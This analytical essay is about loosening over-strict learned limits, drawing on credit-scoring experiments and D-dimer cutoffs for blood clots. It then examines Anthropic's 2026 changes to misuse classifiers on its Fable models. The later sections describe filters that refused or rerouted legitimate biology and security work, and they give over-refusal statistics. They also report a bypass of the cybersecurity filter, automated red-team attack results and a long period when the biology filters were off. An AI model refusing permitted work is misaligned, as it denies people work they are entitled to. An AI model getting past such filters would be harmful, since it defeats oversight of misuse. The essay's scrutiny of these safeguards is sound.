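|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all default | 31.4% |
| Label them with a fixed cutoff on the predicted risk | 24.6% |
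| Reweight similar accepted applicants | 23.5% |
| The researchers' new method | 22.1% |

Treating every refused applicant as a bad risk produced a much worse model than ignoring them. The new method did best, but it lowered the bad rate by less than 2 points. It first discards the refused applicants who are least like accepted ones and those so similar that they add little, then labels only the cases it can predict with the most confidence. Most of the improvement came from that first filter. Guesses about refused applicants seem to be more useful close to the old limit than far beyond it.

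Kozodoi and colleagues had more success predicting how a model would perform. They assigned each refused applicant a random outcome, using an earlier risk score as the probability, then calculated the model's performance and averaged it over many repetitions. The typical error in the predicted bad rate fell from 3.6 points to 1.3. This is a good way to compare acceptance policies, but a lender can't use it to check whether its score is too high. If applicants with a score of 13% are each assigned a 13% chance of default, about 13% of them will default in the simulation, whatever their true default rate.

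### Approving refused applicants at random

Monedo's random sample settles the question directly, but about 1,300 of its 1,967 loans were bad, compared with about 770 at the usual 39% bad rate. A lender that only wants to move its limit a little can learn what it needs at lower cost by approving only applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected.

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports such an experiment with a South African lender that made four-month loans at 200% annual interest. Senior managers suspected that their branches were too strict. Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 new applicants. They approved 1,405 and rejected 705 as clearly unsuitable, for reasons such as suspected fraud or heavy debts. That left 787 marginal rejections. A computer then randomly selected 325 of these for approval, with a 50% chance for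 applicants with better credit scores and 25% for the rest.

The officers followed this instruction only 53% of the time, partly because their pay depended on how their loans performed. The experiment therefore produced 172 loans. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer selected with everyone it didn't, whether or not they got a loan, because comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would have mixed the effect of a loan with the officers' judgement about who deserved one.

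An independent firm that did not know about the experiment surveyed 626 of the applicants' households 6 to 12 months later. Applicants selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were about 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. They also reported somewhat more stress and depression, but this result was only marginally significant. An index of all the outcomes showed a small improvement. After two years, the selected applicants' credit scores were no worse than the others', which is evidence against the fear that such loans trap people in debt.

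The lender seems to have made money too. Of the marginal borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new borrowers. A borrower who repaid on schedule returned 1.47 times the loan amount, so before staff costs the lender breaks even if 68% repay in full and the rest pay nothing. Karlan and Zinman conclude that the marginal loans were probably profitable, though much less so than ordinary ones. But with 172 loans, the marginal borrowers' repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points lower to 2 points higher than that of ordinary new borrowers.

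The results support loosening the way the lender did it, with officers picking the better half of the marginal applicants. A lender that automatically approved all 787 might have lost money. The experiment provides no evidence about the 705 clear rejections, and high interest rates like these can cover far more defaults than a bank's can. The benefits to borrowers may not carry over to other places. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe a similar experiment in Manila, which did not support the usual claim that small loans raise business profits and household spending.

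### Raising the limit on a blood test for clots

Emergency doctors faced a similar decision about a test for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The test measures D-dimer, a protein fragment released when clots break down. If a patient is not at high risk and has a level below 500 micrograms per litre, doctors can rule out a clot. Otherwise the patient gets a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation and an injected dye that can harm the kidneys. But D-dimer rises with age even in people without clots. The test could rule out a clot in 60% of patients under 40 but in only 5% of those over 80, so most older patients got a scan.

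The score here is a blood measurement, not a model's output, but it has the same fault as a score that is biased for one group. Researchers proposed a limit of ten times the patient's age for everyone aged 50 or over, so an 80-year-old would need a scan only above 800. Unlike the lender, they could check the new limit against old records, because patients above the old limit had been scanned. They did this for thousands of patients before anyone went without a scan.

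Righini, Van Es and colleagues then tested the new limit on real decisions in 19 European hospitals in the ADJUST-PE study, reported in *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (2014). They followed patients whose D-dimer fell between the old and new limits, and who therefore went home without a scan or treatment. Before starting, they decided that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed clots in this group must not exceed 3%, about the rate after a normal result from the best available imaging. Two missed clots among 240 patients would just meet that standard. Few patients fall between the limits, so the researchers calculated that they would need to recruit about 3,200 people to find those 240.

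They recruited 3,346 patients and followed 331 who fell between the limits for three months. One of the 331 had a clot, a rate of 0.3% with an upper bound of 1.7%. Among patients aged 75 or over who were not at high risk, the share who could avoid a scan rose from 6% to 30%.

The main weakness is that seven of the 331 patients died and only one had an autopsy. Independent experts attributed all seven deaths to other obvious causes, such as advanced cancer. If the six patients without autopsies had died of clots, the upper bound would be 4.3% and the new limit would have failed. That seems unlikely, and a later study found no clots in another 269 patients between the limits. According to *Raising the D-dimer bar*, the two studies together give a rate of 0.17%, with an upper bound of 0.94%.

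ADJUST-PE had no control group. In *Effect of a Diagnostic Strategy Using an Elevated and Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Threshold*, Freund, Chauvin and colleagues (2021) tested a looser rule in a randomised trial at 18 emergency departments in France and Spain. Each department used the age-adjusted limit for four months and the looser rule for another four, in random order. The looser rule raised the limit to 1,000 for patients who had no signs of a leg clot, were not coughing blood, and had a more likely explanation for their symptoms. Everyone else kept the age-adjusted limit.

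This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new rule is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 1.35 percentage points. The trial included 1,414 patients, and the main analysis covered the 1,271 who were eligible, followed the protocol and had known outcomes. Doctors missed clots in 1 of 648 patients under the looser rule (0.15%) and in 5 of 623 under the age-adjusted limit (0.80%). The data were compatible with the looser rule's miss rate being at most 0.21 percentage points higher, well within the margin. Scans were done on 30% of patients under the looser rule, compared with 40% under the age-adjusted limit.

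However, most patients in the trial would have been treated the same way under either rule. The patients who matter most had a D-dimer above the age-adjusted limit but below 1,000. None of them had a missed clot, but the upper bound on their rate was 5.36%, far above the 1.85% the researchers had set as acceptable for the new strategy overall. That bound implies a group of only about 67 people. Even if one in ten of them had a missed clot, the overall rate would have risen by only about 1 point, so the looser rule could still have been within the margin.

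Later evidence suggests that this gap in the trial mattered. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) reviews two checks of looser rules on other patients. Overall, the rules missed clots in 1.2% and 2.3% of the people they cleared, which seemed safe. But among those who would have needed a scan under the age-adjusted limit, 6.3% of 272 patients and 8.7% of 414 had clots. The 8.7% figure, and possibly the 6.3% one, includes clots that doctors found at the first visit. The trial could count only clots that came to light later, so its results aren't directly comparable. Even so, anyone who loosens a limit should report the failure rate separately for the cases that newly pass.

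A limit that is safe in one population can fail in another. *Adjusted D-dimer cutoff levels to rule out pulmonary embolism* examined 368 people hospitalized with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Switching to the age-adjusted limit would have cleared 51 more patients, but about 3 of them had clots, and the share of clots the test caught would have fallen from 94% to 76%. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to apply the emergency-room results to these patients.

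### How many cases are enough

When no harm occurs in a trial, a simple formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all turn out well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. With no events in 300 cases, the rate is probably below 1%. (Published intervals are usually two-sided, which makes the bound slightly higher.) The table shows how the number of cases needed grows as the acceptable rate falls.

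| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no events | Cases needed with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 160 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

These are minimums. If the true rate is 0.5%, which meets a 1% standard, there is only a 22% chance of no events in 300 cases, so most trials of that size would fail to approve a safe limit. The cases must also come from people who pass only under the new limit. ADJUST-PE expected to recruit about 13 people for each one between the two limits, and at that ratio a bound of 1 in 100,000 would require 4 million recruits.

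People often read too much into an absence of harm. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* reports that the age-adjusted limit would have cleared 23 more patients, none of whom had a clot, and concludes that this confirms the limit is safe. But with no clots in only 23 patients, the true rate could still be 12%. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep Vein Thrombosis* (2026), which tested the same limit for leg clots, found none in 161 patients whose results fell between the two limits and reported an upper bound of 2.3%. It concludes, with suitable caution, that the limit "may safely rule out" these clots.

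### Exploring just past the old limit

The imaginary lender can afford to experiment near the limit because its possible losses there are small. Suppose it approves applicants with scores between 10% and 11%. If the score is 3 points too high, about 7.5% of them will default. If the score is unbiased, about 10.5% will. If the bias is real, about 590 loans would give the lender an 80% chance of ruling out an unbiased score with 95% confidence.

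If there is no bias, the lender loses about 0.05 units per loan (a unit being the profit on a good loan), or 30 units in total, little more than the cost of three defaults. If the bias is real, the lender gains about 150 units while it learns. Lending to the same number of applicants with a true default risk of 30% would lose nearly 1,200 units. Exploring cases just beyond a limit set by weighing costs loses little, because each case nearly breaks even on average.

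The lender should then wait for the outcomes before moving on to scores between 11% and 12%, because outcomes from the first group provide little evidence about the second. It should choose applicants at random within each band. If loan officers choose them, as in South Africa, the results cover only the people the officers trusted. The lender also needs to decide in advance how many loans to make and what default rate would end the trial.

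This kind of exploration is acceptable when each miss does little harm and the lender can stop before much harm accumulates and compensate anyone who is hurt. A bad four-month loan meets these conditions fairly well for the lender, which can write it off, but less clearly for a borrower who ends up in debt. The people who bear the risk should also have a say. Patients in the French and Spanish trial consented, but the South African applicants didn't know that a computer had randomised part of the decision. A missed lung clot can kill, so the clot studies can't be justified on the grounds that the harm is small or can be compensated. They were defensible because they had evidence from earlier scans and followed patients closely, and because unnecessary scans were also harming patients.

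### Learning without letting cases through

Some harms are too serious to risk by deliberately allowing any blocked cases to observe the outcomes, and catastrophic misuse of an AI model is the clearest example. For these harms, designers have to rely on less direct evidence.

**Simulation** can test a looser limit without hurting anyone, but the result is only as good as the simulator's model of the cases beyond the limit. A simulator built from records that the constraint has already filtered will extrapolate to those cases, much as reject inference does. Old records are more reliable when they contain the true outcomes of blocked cases, as the CT scans did. In other areas of medicine, blocking a case means treating it, which changes the outcome.

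**Proxy outcomes** replace the harm with something easier to observe. Courts use re-arrest as a proxy for crime, but re-arrest also depends on where the police patrol. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that re-arrest is observed only for defendants whom a judge released, so a proxy doesn't necessarily solve the problem of selective labels. Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose chance of recovery nobody could observe because of decisions about their treatment. It scores predictions for these patients separately from predictions for patients with known outcomes, which is sensible because experts may share the pessimism that made the constraint too strict.

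**Natural experiments** use differences that already exist between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to its officers more or less at random. A strict officer approves 50% of applicants, of whom 6% default, and a lenient one approves 70%, of whom 8% default. Out of every 100 applicants, the strict officer has 3 defaults and the lenient one has 5.6. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus 20 more, the default rate among those 20 is

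$$\frac{5.6-3.0}{20}=13\%$$

The lenient officer's overall rate of 8% looks acceptable, but the rate among the extra borrowers exceeds a 10% limit. This method costs nothing and uses real outcomes. It fails if the lenient officer tends to get safer applicants, or if the two officers differ in skill as well as strictness. It also provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses. When a single model applies the same limit to everyone, there may be no lenient officer to use for comparison, but a past outage or a branch that used a different limit can sometimes serve instead.

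## Loosening a misuse classifier on a deployed AI model

AI developers have to choose how strict their misuse filters should be, but they can't let someone try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a filter was too strict. In the summer of 2026, the American company Anthropic changed the filters on its Claude Fable models three times. It published evidence about both false alarms and misses for its cybersecurity filter. For its biology filter, where a miss could do the most harm, it published how much blocked requests fell but no miss rate.

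### How the filter works

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the cybersecurity filter in more detail. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, based partly on the probe's result.

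A fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. By the reasoning behind the lender's 10% limit, that justifies a stricter filter. But false alarms still do some harm. Anthropic offers vetted organisations Mythos 5.1, which differs from Fable 5.1 only in having looser filters. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos scores 60.9% on a coding test and Fable scores 55.8%.

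Anthropic also makes the filter too strict on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", so they block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
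- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, which is normal work for security professionals but also useful to attackers. The filter should block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share of them as part of the margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging. The filter isn't meant to block this, and when it does, Anthropic considers the block a likely false alarm.

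European banks must state the size of their safety margins separately from their corrections for error. Anthropic shows its margin in a diagram but doesn't state its size, so outsiders can't tell whether a later loosening of the classifier removes error or deliberate caution.

### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The company reported that its filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but nearly all of a biologist's requests would have gone to a weaker model.

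The first change made the cybersecurity filter stricter. On June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way past it, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

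On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that define what to block, to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a fallback model fell by about 85%. The filter still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Those requests now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 is better at biology, the switch is a further loosening that the 85% doesn't include.

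Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with a looser cybersecurity filter. Anthropic says the filter produces 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. It also says users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because many blocks on requests to find vulnerabilities were correct under the old rules, so allowing those requests reduces interventions without reducing false positives.

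The biology figure has a similar problem. In August, the 85% referred to all biology fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported simply that medical or biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions.

### A better classifier or a higher limit

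A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful requests, because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Raising the limit on the same classifier also reduces false alarms, but it normally lets more harmful requests through, because some that were blocked before score below the new limit. Most real updates combine a better classifier with a higher limit.

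Suppose a filter scores every request and blocks those that score above a limit. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful requests follow another of the same width, with an average 2 standard deviations higher. The limit is so low that the filter blocks 95% of harmless requests. The table shows several ways to change the limit.

| Filter | Gap between the averages | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests missed |
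|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 95% | 0.013% |
| Same classifier, higher limit | 2 | 14% | 18% |
| Better classifier, misses held constant | 3 | 74% | 0.013% |
| Better classifier, limit set to cut false alarms by 85% | 3 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Much better classifier, same cut in false alarms | 4.7 | 14% | 0.013% |

In this example, widening the gap from 2 to 3 is a large improvement, but alone it reduces false alarms by only 22%. A team that wants to cut them by 85% also has to accept many more misses, unless its classifier becomes far better. Attackers who disguise their requests would cause even more misses.

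Anthropic says its August classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving into the safety margin. Both are probably true, but the 85% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

The September change also redefined what counts as harmful, a decision about acceptable risk for which Anthropic had a reasonable argument. Finding flaws in source code helps the people who maintain it, while finding them in compiled programs is more often useful to attackers, so Anthropic still blocks the latter. Its tests also suggest that Fable 5.1 adds little to what users could already do. On one test of finding flaws in open-source software, the underlying model succeeded in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already allowed this work. The new model was much better than Opus 5 at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into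 working attacks, succeeding in 245 of 250 trials compared with 131, but Anthropic still blocks that use.

### Why a fall in blocked requests is weak evidence

Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A strict filter blocks 950,000 requests, including 99 of the harmful ones. An update then cuts the number of blocked requests by 85%, which lets 807,500 more through.

If all 807,500 freed requests are harmless, the filter still misses only one harmful request. But if 49 of them are harmful, it misses 50 and catches only half, even though those 49 are just 0.006% of the freed requests. Freeing requests at random would produce the same 85% while letting through about 84 more harmful requests.

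The figure of 100 is invented, but the real number is above zero. The American radio station WDBO reports that Anthropic found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

Freeing 807,451 harmless requests might still be worthwhile even if it adds 49 misses. The lender treated a default as nine times as bad as a lost good loan. Here, loosening the classifier is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 16,500 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true for a filter on rude jokes. For a filter on biological weapons, a miss could be far worse than that, especially since a false alarm often means only that a slightly weaker model answers.

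Checking a random sample of freed requests would be a slow way to find the misses. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to read about 49,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful request. Unlike the lender, a developer can do much better by asking experts to write 1,000 harmful requests and running both the old and the new classifier on them, without generating any answers. A rise in the miss rate from 1% to 50% would be obvious. Real attackers may disguise their intentions better than the experts do, so the test wouldn't give the true miss rate in use, but it would probably reveal a large increase.

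### The published evidence

| Change | Evidence Anthropic published | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter cybersecurity filter, June 30 | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards | How many more harmless requests it blocks |
| Looser biology filter, August 7 | About 85% fewer fallbacks; experts gave feedback on the new rules; Anthropic checked the new classifier on harmful and dual-use content | Any miss rate, before or after |
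| Looser cybersecurity filter, September 1 | About 60% fewer interventions; detection rates on harmful examples; simulated attacks on the old and new versions | The miss rate in real use; how much of the 60% comes from newly permitted work |

Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 90%. Anthropic may not want to publish details that would help attackers, but an overall miss rate on a private set of examples would reveal very little.

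The evidence for the September cybersecurity change is much stronger. According to the system card, the classifiers got the top score on a test of how many harmful examples they flag. Fable 5.1 also resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did when the attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model per task. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours without getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that extracted useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and 2 of 100 dual-use ones.

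These results don't rule out a moderate rise in misses. No successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, and if both versions of a filter catch every example in a test, the test can't show which is better. Anthropic also drew the examples for its vulnerability tests from traffic that its own monitoring probes had picked out. If the filter's probe misses the same kinds of requests as those probes, the test won't include them, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

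### Measuring refusals and misses together

Anthropic's system card reports both kinds of error for the models without the classifiers. Testers gave each model harmful requests and harmless but sensitive ones, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested the API, the version for software developers, without standing instructions. The Claude.ai website adds instructions that include safety guidance.

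| Model | Harmful requests assisted, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests assisted, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 assisted with harmful requests considerably more often than Fable 5, while refusals of harmless requests fell from almost zero to zero. Counting only refusals would make this look like an improvement. Anthropic attributes most of the gap in harmful assistance between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where its strict grading penalised many answers that discouraged drug use but included practical details. The change on Claude.ai looks like a real improvement, because refusals of harmless requests fell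 by about 40% with almost no change in harmful assistance.

The underlying model also did worse than its predecessor in long API conversations about biological weapons. Fable 5.1 therefore depends more on the biology classifier, less than a month after Anthropic loosened it.

Research suggests that reducing both error rates at once is hard. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested many language models on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that merely sound harmful. Models that rejected more harmful prompts usually rejected more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. Most of the differences between models therefore resembled a change in threshold more than an improvement in the classifier.

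Anthropic's researchers have shown that a classifier can do better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier filter of the type used in Fable 5. The filter reduced the success rate of 10,000 simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. With similar measurements for the old and new biology filters, we could answer most of the questions about the August change.

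### OpenAI's relaxation of ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of concerns about users' mental health. He said new safety tools would let it relax most of those restrictions. About two weeks later, OpenAI published results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

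This is a before-and-after measurement of misses, which Anthropic's biology announcement lacks. However, it compared two versions of a model, not ChatGPT before and after OpenAI relaxed its restrictions. It supports the claim that OpenAI had better tools but doesn't show how far OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions by relying on them.

OpenAI was also in a better position to detect harm. It estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With that many cases, it could measure even a small rise in the share of bad responses. Requests for help with biological weapons are probably far too rare for that.

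Like Anthropic, OpenAI has since launched a model with filters that it expects to loosen. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards on Astra, its September 2026 model, to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly's blog post for a company that sells controls for AI agents.

### Traffic that ran without the biology filter

A period when a filter was accidentally off could provide the missing evidence. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such period, which the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and the people it paid to give feedback on them. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The software setting that turned off the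 classifiers also turned off the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything these people had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's defences.

The figure of 62, though tiny, isn't good evidence for loosening the classifier on Fable 5. The contractors were doing paid work, and someone planning an attack might behave very differently on a public service. The review period also ended before Fable 5 came out, and a more capable model may attract more dangerous requests. Sonnet 5 could have overlooked well-disguised requests, which are also the ones a looser classifier is most likely to miss. Above all, the review estimated how often contractors made harmful requests, but the risk of the August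 change depends on how many such requests the new classifier lets through.

Anthropic could still use the 1,197 flagged transcripts as a test, by running the old and new classifiers on all of them and counting how many each would have stopped. The counts would overstate how well both classifiers catch dangerous transcripts, since another model had already recognised them all as dangerous. But if the new classifier stopped far fewer than the old one, that would be a clear warning.

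### Critics of the filters

Some people with legitimate work found the original filters much too strict. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite Salmon, his widely used program for analysing gene activity, in the programming language Rust. The filter immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists translating code into more secure languages as benign, and moving from C++ to Rust is a standard example, though the biology in the request may have set off a different classifier. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the filter rerouted his routine work responding to cyberattacks, which Anthropic also lists as benign.

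The later changes help these two groups to different degrees. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive security tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. In biology, the August change mainly helps doctors with clinical questions and people who want to understand a lab result or study for a course. Professional researchers remain blocked unless they join a special access programme. Anthropic counts those blocks as correct, so its false positive figures exclude them even when the research is harmless.

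These complaints also create commercial pressure to loosen the classifier. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Customers notice every false alarm but would rarely hear about misuse that the classifier missed.

Other critics want outsiders to check Anthropic's claims. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August risk report but didn't, and urges it to request one next time. He accepts that a company should be able to relax its safety rules on good evidence, but thinks the bar should be much higher than it is now. Eleven months of unfiltered traffic is a good argument for outside checks because it shows that a safeguard can fail for a long time without its owner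 noticing.

An outside check wouldn't require Anthropic to publish anything that helps attackers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with similar access could test both biology classifiers on a private set of harmful requests and publish only the two miss rates.

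## Approving, monitoring and reversing the change

Even if an outside reviewer published both miss rates, somebody would still have to decide whether the looser filter was safe enough. That person would need a standard of evidence and a way to restore the old limit if the decision turned out badly.

### The burden of proof

Some people think loosening a constraint should take no more evidence than tightening it. Needless restriction harms people too, as it did when older patients had CT scans they didn't need, and there is no special reason to keep a limit that rests on an error. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, among others, and the other dangers it lists there are lower investment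 and losing ground to foreign competitors. The list doesn't include injury to patients, although the letter supports patient safety elsewhere.

Others want more evidence before loosening, at least when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who get none of the benefit. A biologist whose request was wrongly blocked can try again after the next update, but nobody can undo an attack.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended it to earlier stages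 of research, such as deciding whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumour. People who test a misuse filter make similar choices when they label an ambiguous request as harmful or harmless, and those labels affect the miss rate they report.

The argument can be turned into a simple rule. Suppose a loosening gains *G* if it is safe and loses *L* if it isn't, and *p* is the probability that it is safe. Loosening is better on average when

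$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{L}{G}$$

In the lender's trial of 590 loans, the gain was about 150 units if the bias was real and the loss about 30 if it wasn't, so the lender should go ahead if it thinks the bias is more than 17% likely to be real. If a mistaken loosening would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the designer needs to be 99.9% sure. Both thresholds come from the same rule, which applies equally to tightening. The first side therefore seems right that one standard should cover both directions, though that standard often demands far more evidence for loosening, as the second side argues.

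Irreversible harm makes *L* larger, because the designer can't stop it early. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, observes that a skater who tries thin ice can't arrange to fall in only part way. A designer can often limit the harm by loosening the constraint for a few users first. But the formula adds up gains and losses without accounting for who receives them. If a company and its customers gain while strangers bear the risk, the change may still be unfair even when the total is positive, and the strangers can reasonably ask for stronger evidence or a say in the decision.

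A still more cautious approach is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, which statisticians call the minimax rule. Jeffrey objects that this treats nature as an opponent who wants us to lose. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right but says we lack an account of when. It seems more likely to be right when there is a real opponent, such as an attacker looking for gaps in a misuse filter. A score that underestimates some patients' risk of heart disease faces no such opponent.

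### Who should decide

Jeffrey's main reply to Rudner is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who plans to inject children needs to be much surer that the batch is safe than a vet who plans to inject pet monkeys, so no single verdict can suit both, though both can use a probability.

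Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which also requires a judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answers that the scientist needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he lists the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

For learned constraints, Jeffrey's division of labour is mostly right. If the data are compatible with a bias of 1 to 5 points, the lender's analyst should report that range and the extra defaults that each possible limit would bring. Reporting only that the model is "3 points too high" would hide a decision about risk. But Rudner's point still applies to choices the analyst can't avoid, such as which years of defaults to include. The analyst can publish those choices and show how much the result changes under reasonable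 alternatives.

This division of roles also helps when the designer profits from loosening the constraint. The product team can propose a change, but the people accountable for any harm should decide how much risk to tolerate, and someone with no stake in the launch should check the estimate. An independent reviewer can find out whether the team tried ten analyses and reported the most favourable one. The reviewer can also keep some test cases hidden so that the team can't adjust the model until it passes them.

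Independent review removes one source of bias but may add another in the opposite direction. The public may blame a regulator for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices the benefits lost when it delays a useful one, so reviewers have an incentive to be too cautious. That is a good reason for them to report false alarms as well as misses.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can review changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer that wants to update an AI device several times can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control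 Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The last column of the table shows how the imaginary lender might write each part.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | Equivalent for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve | Raise the limit from 10% to at most 13% to correct overprediction |
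| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the criteria for passing | Lend to a random sample just above the limit; proceed only if defaults stay below a set rate |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect | Expected extra defaults, in total and for each group of applicants |

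One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely matches the problem of a constraint that is too strict. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling, tell users and record the change. If the manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise that use without another application, because the plan didn't include it.

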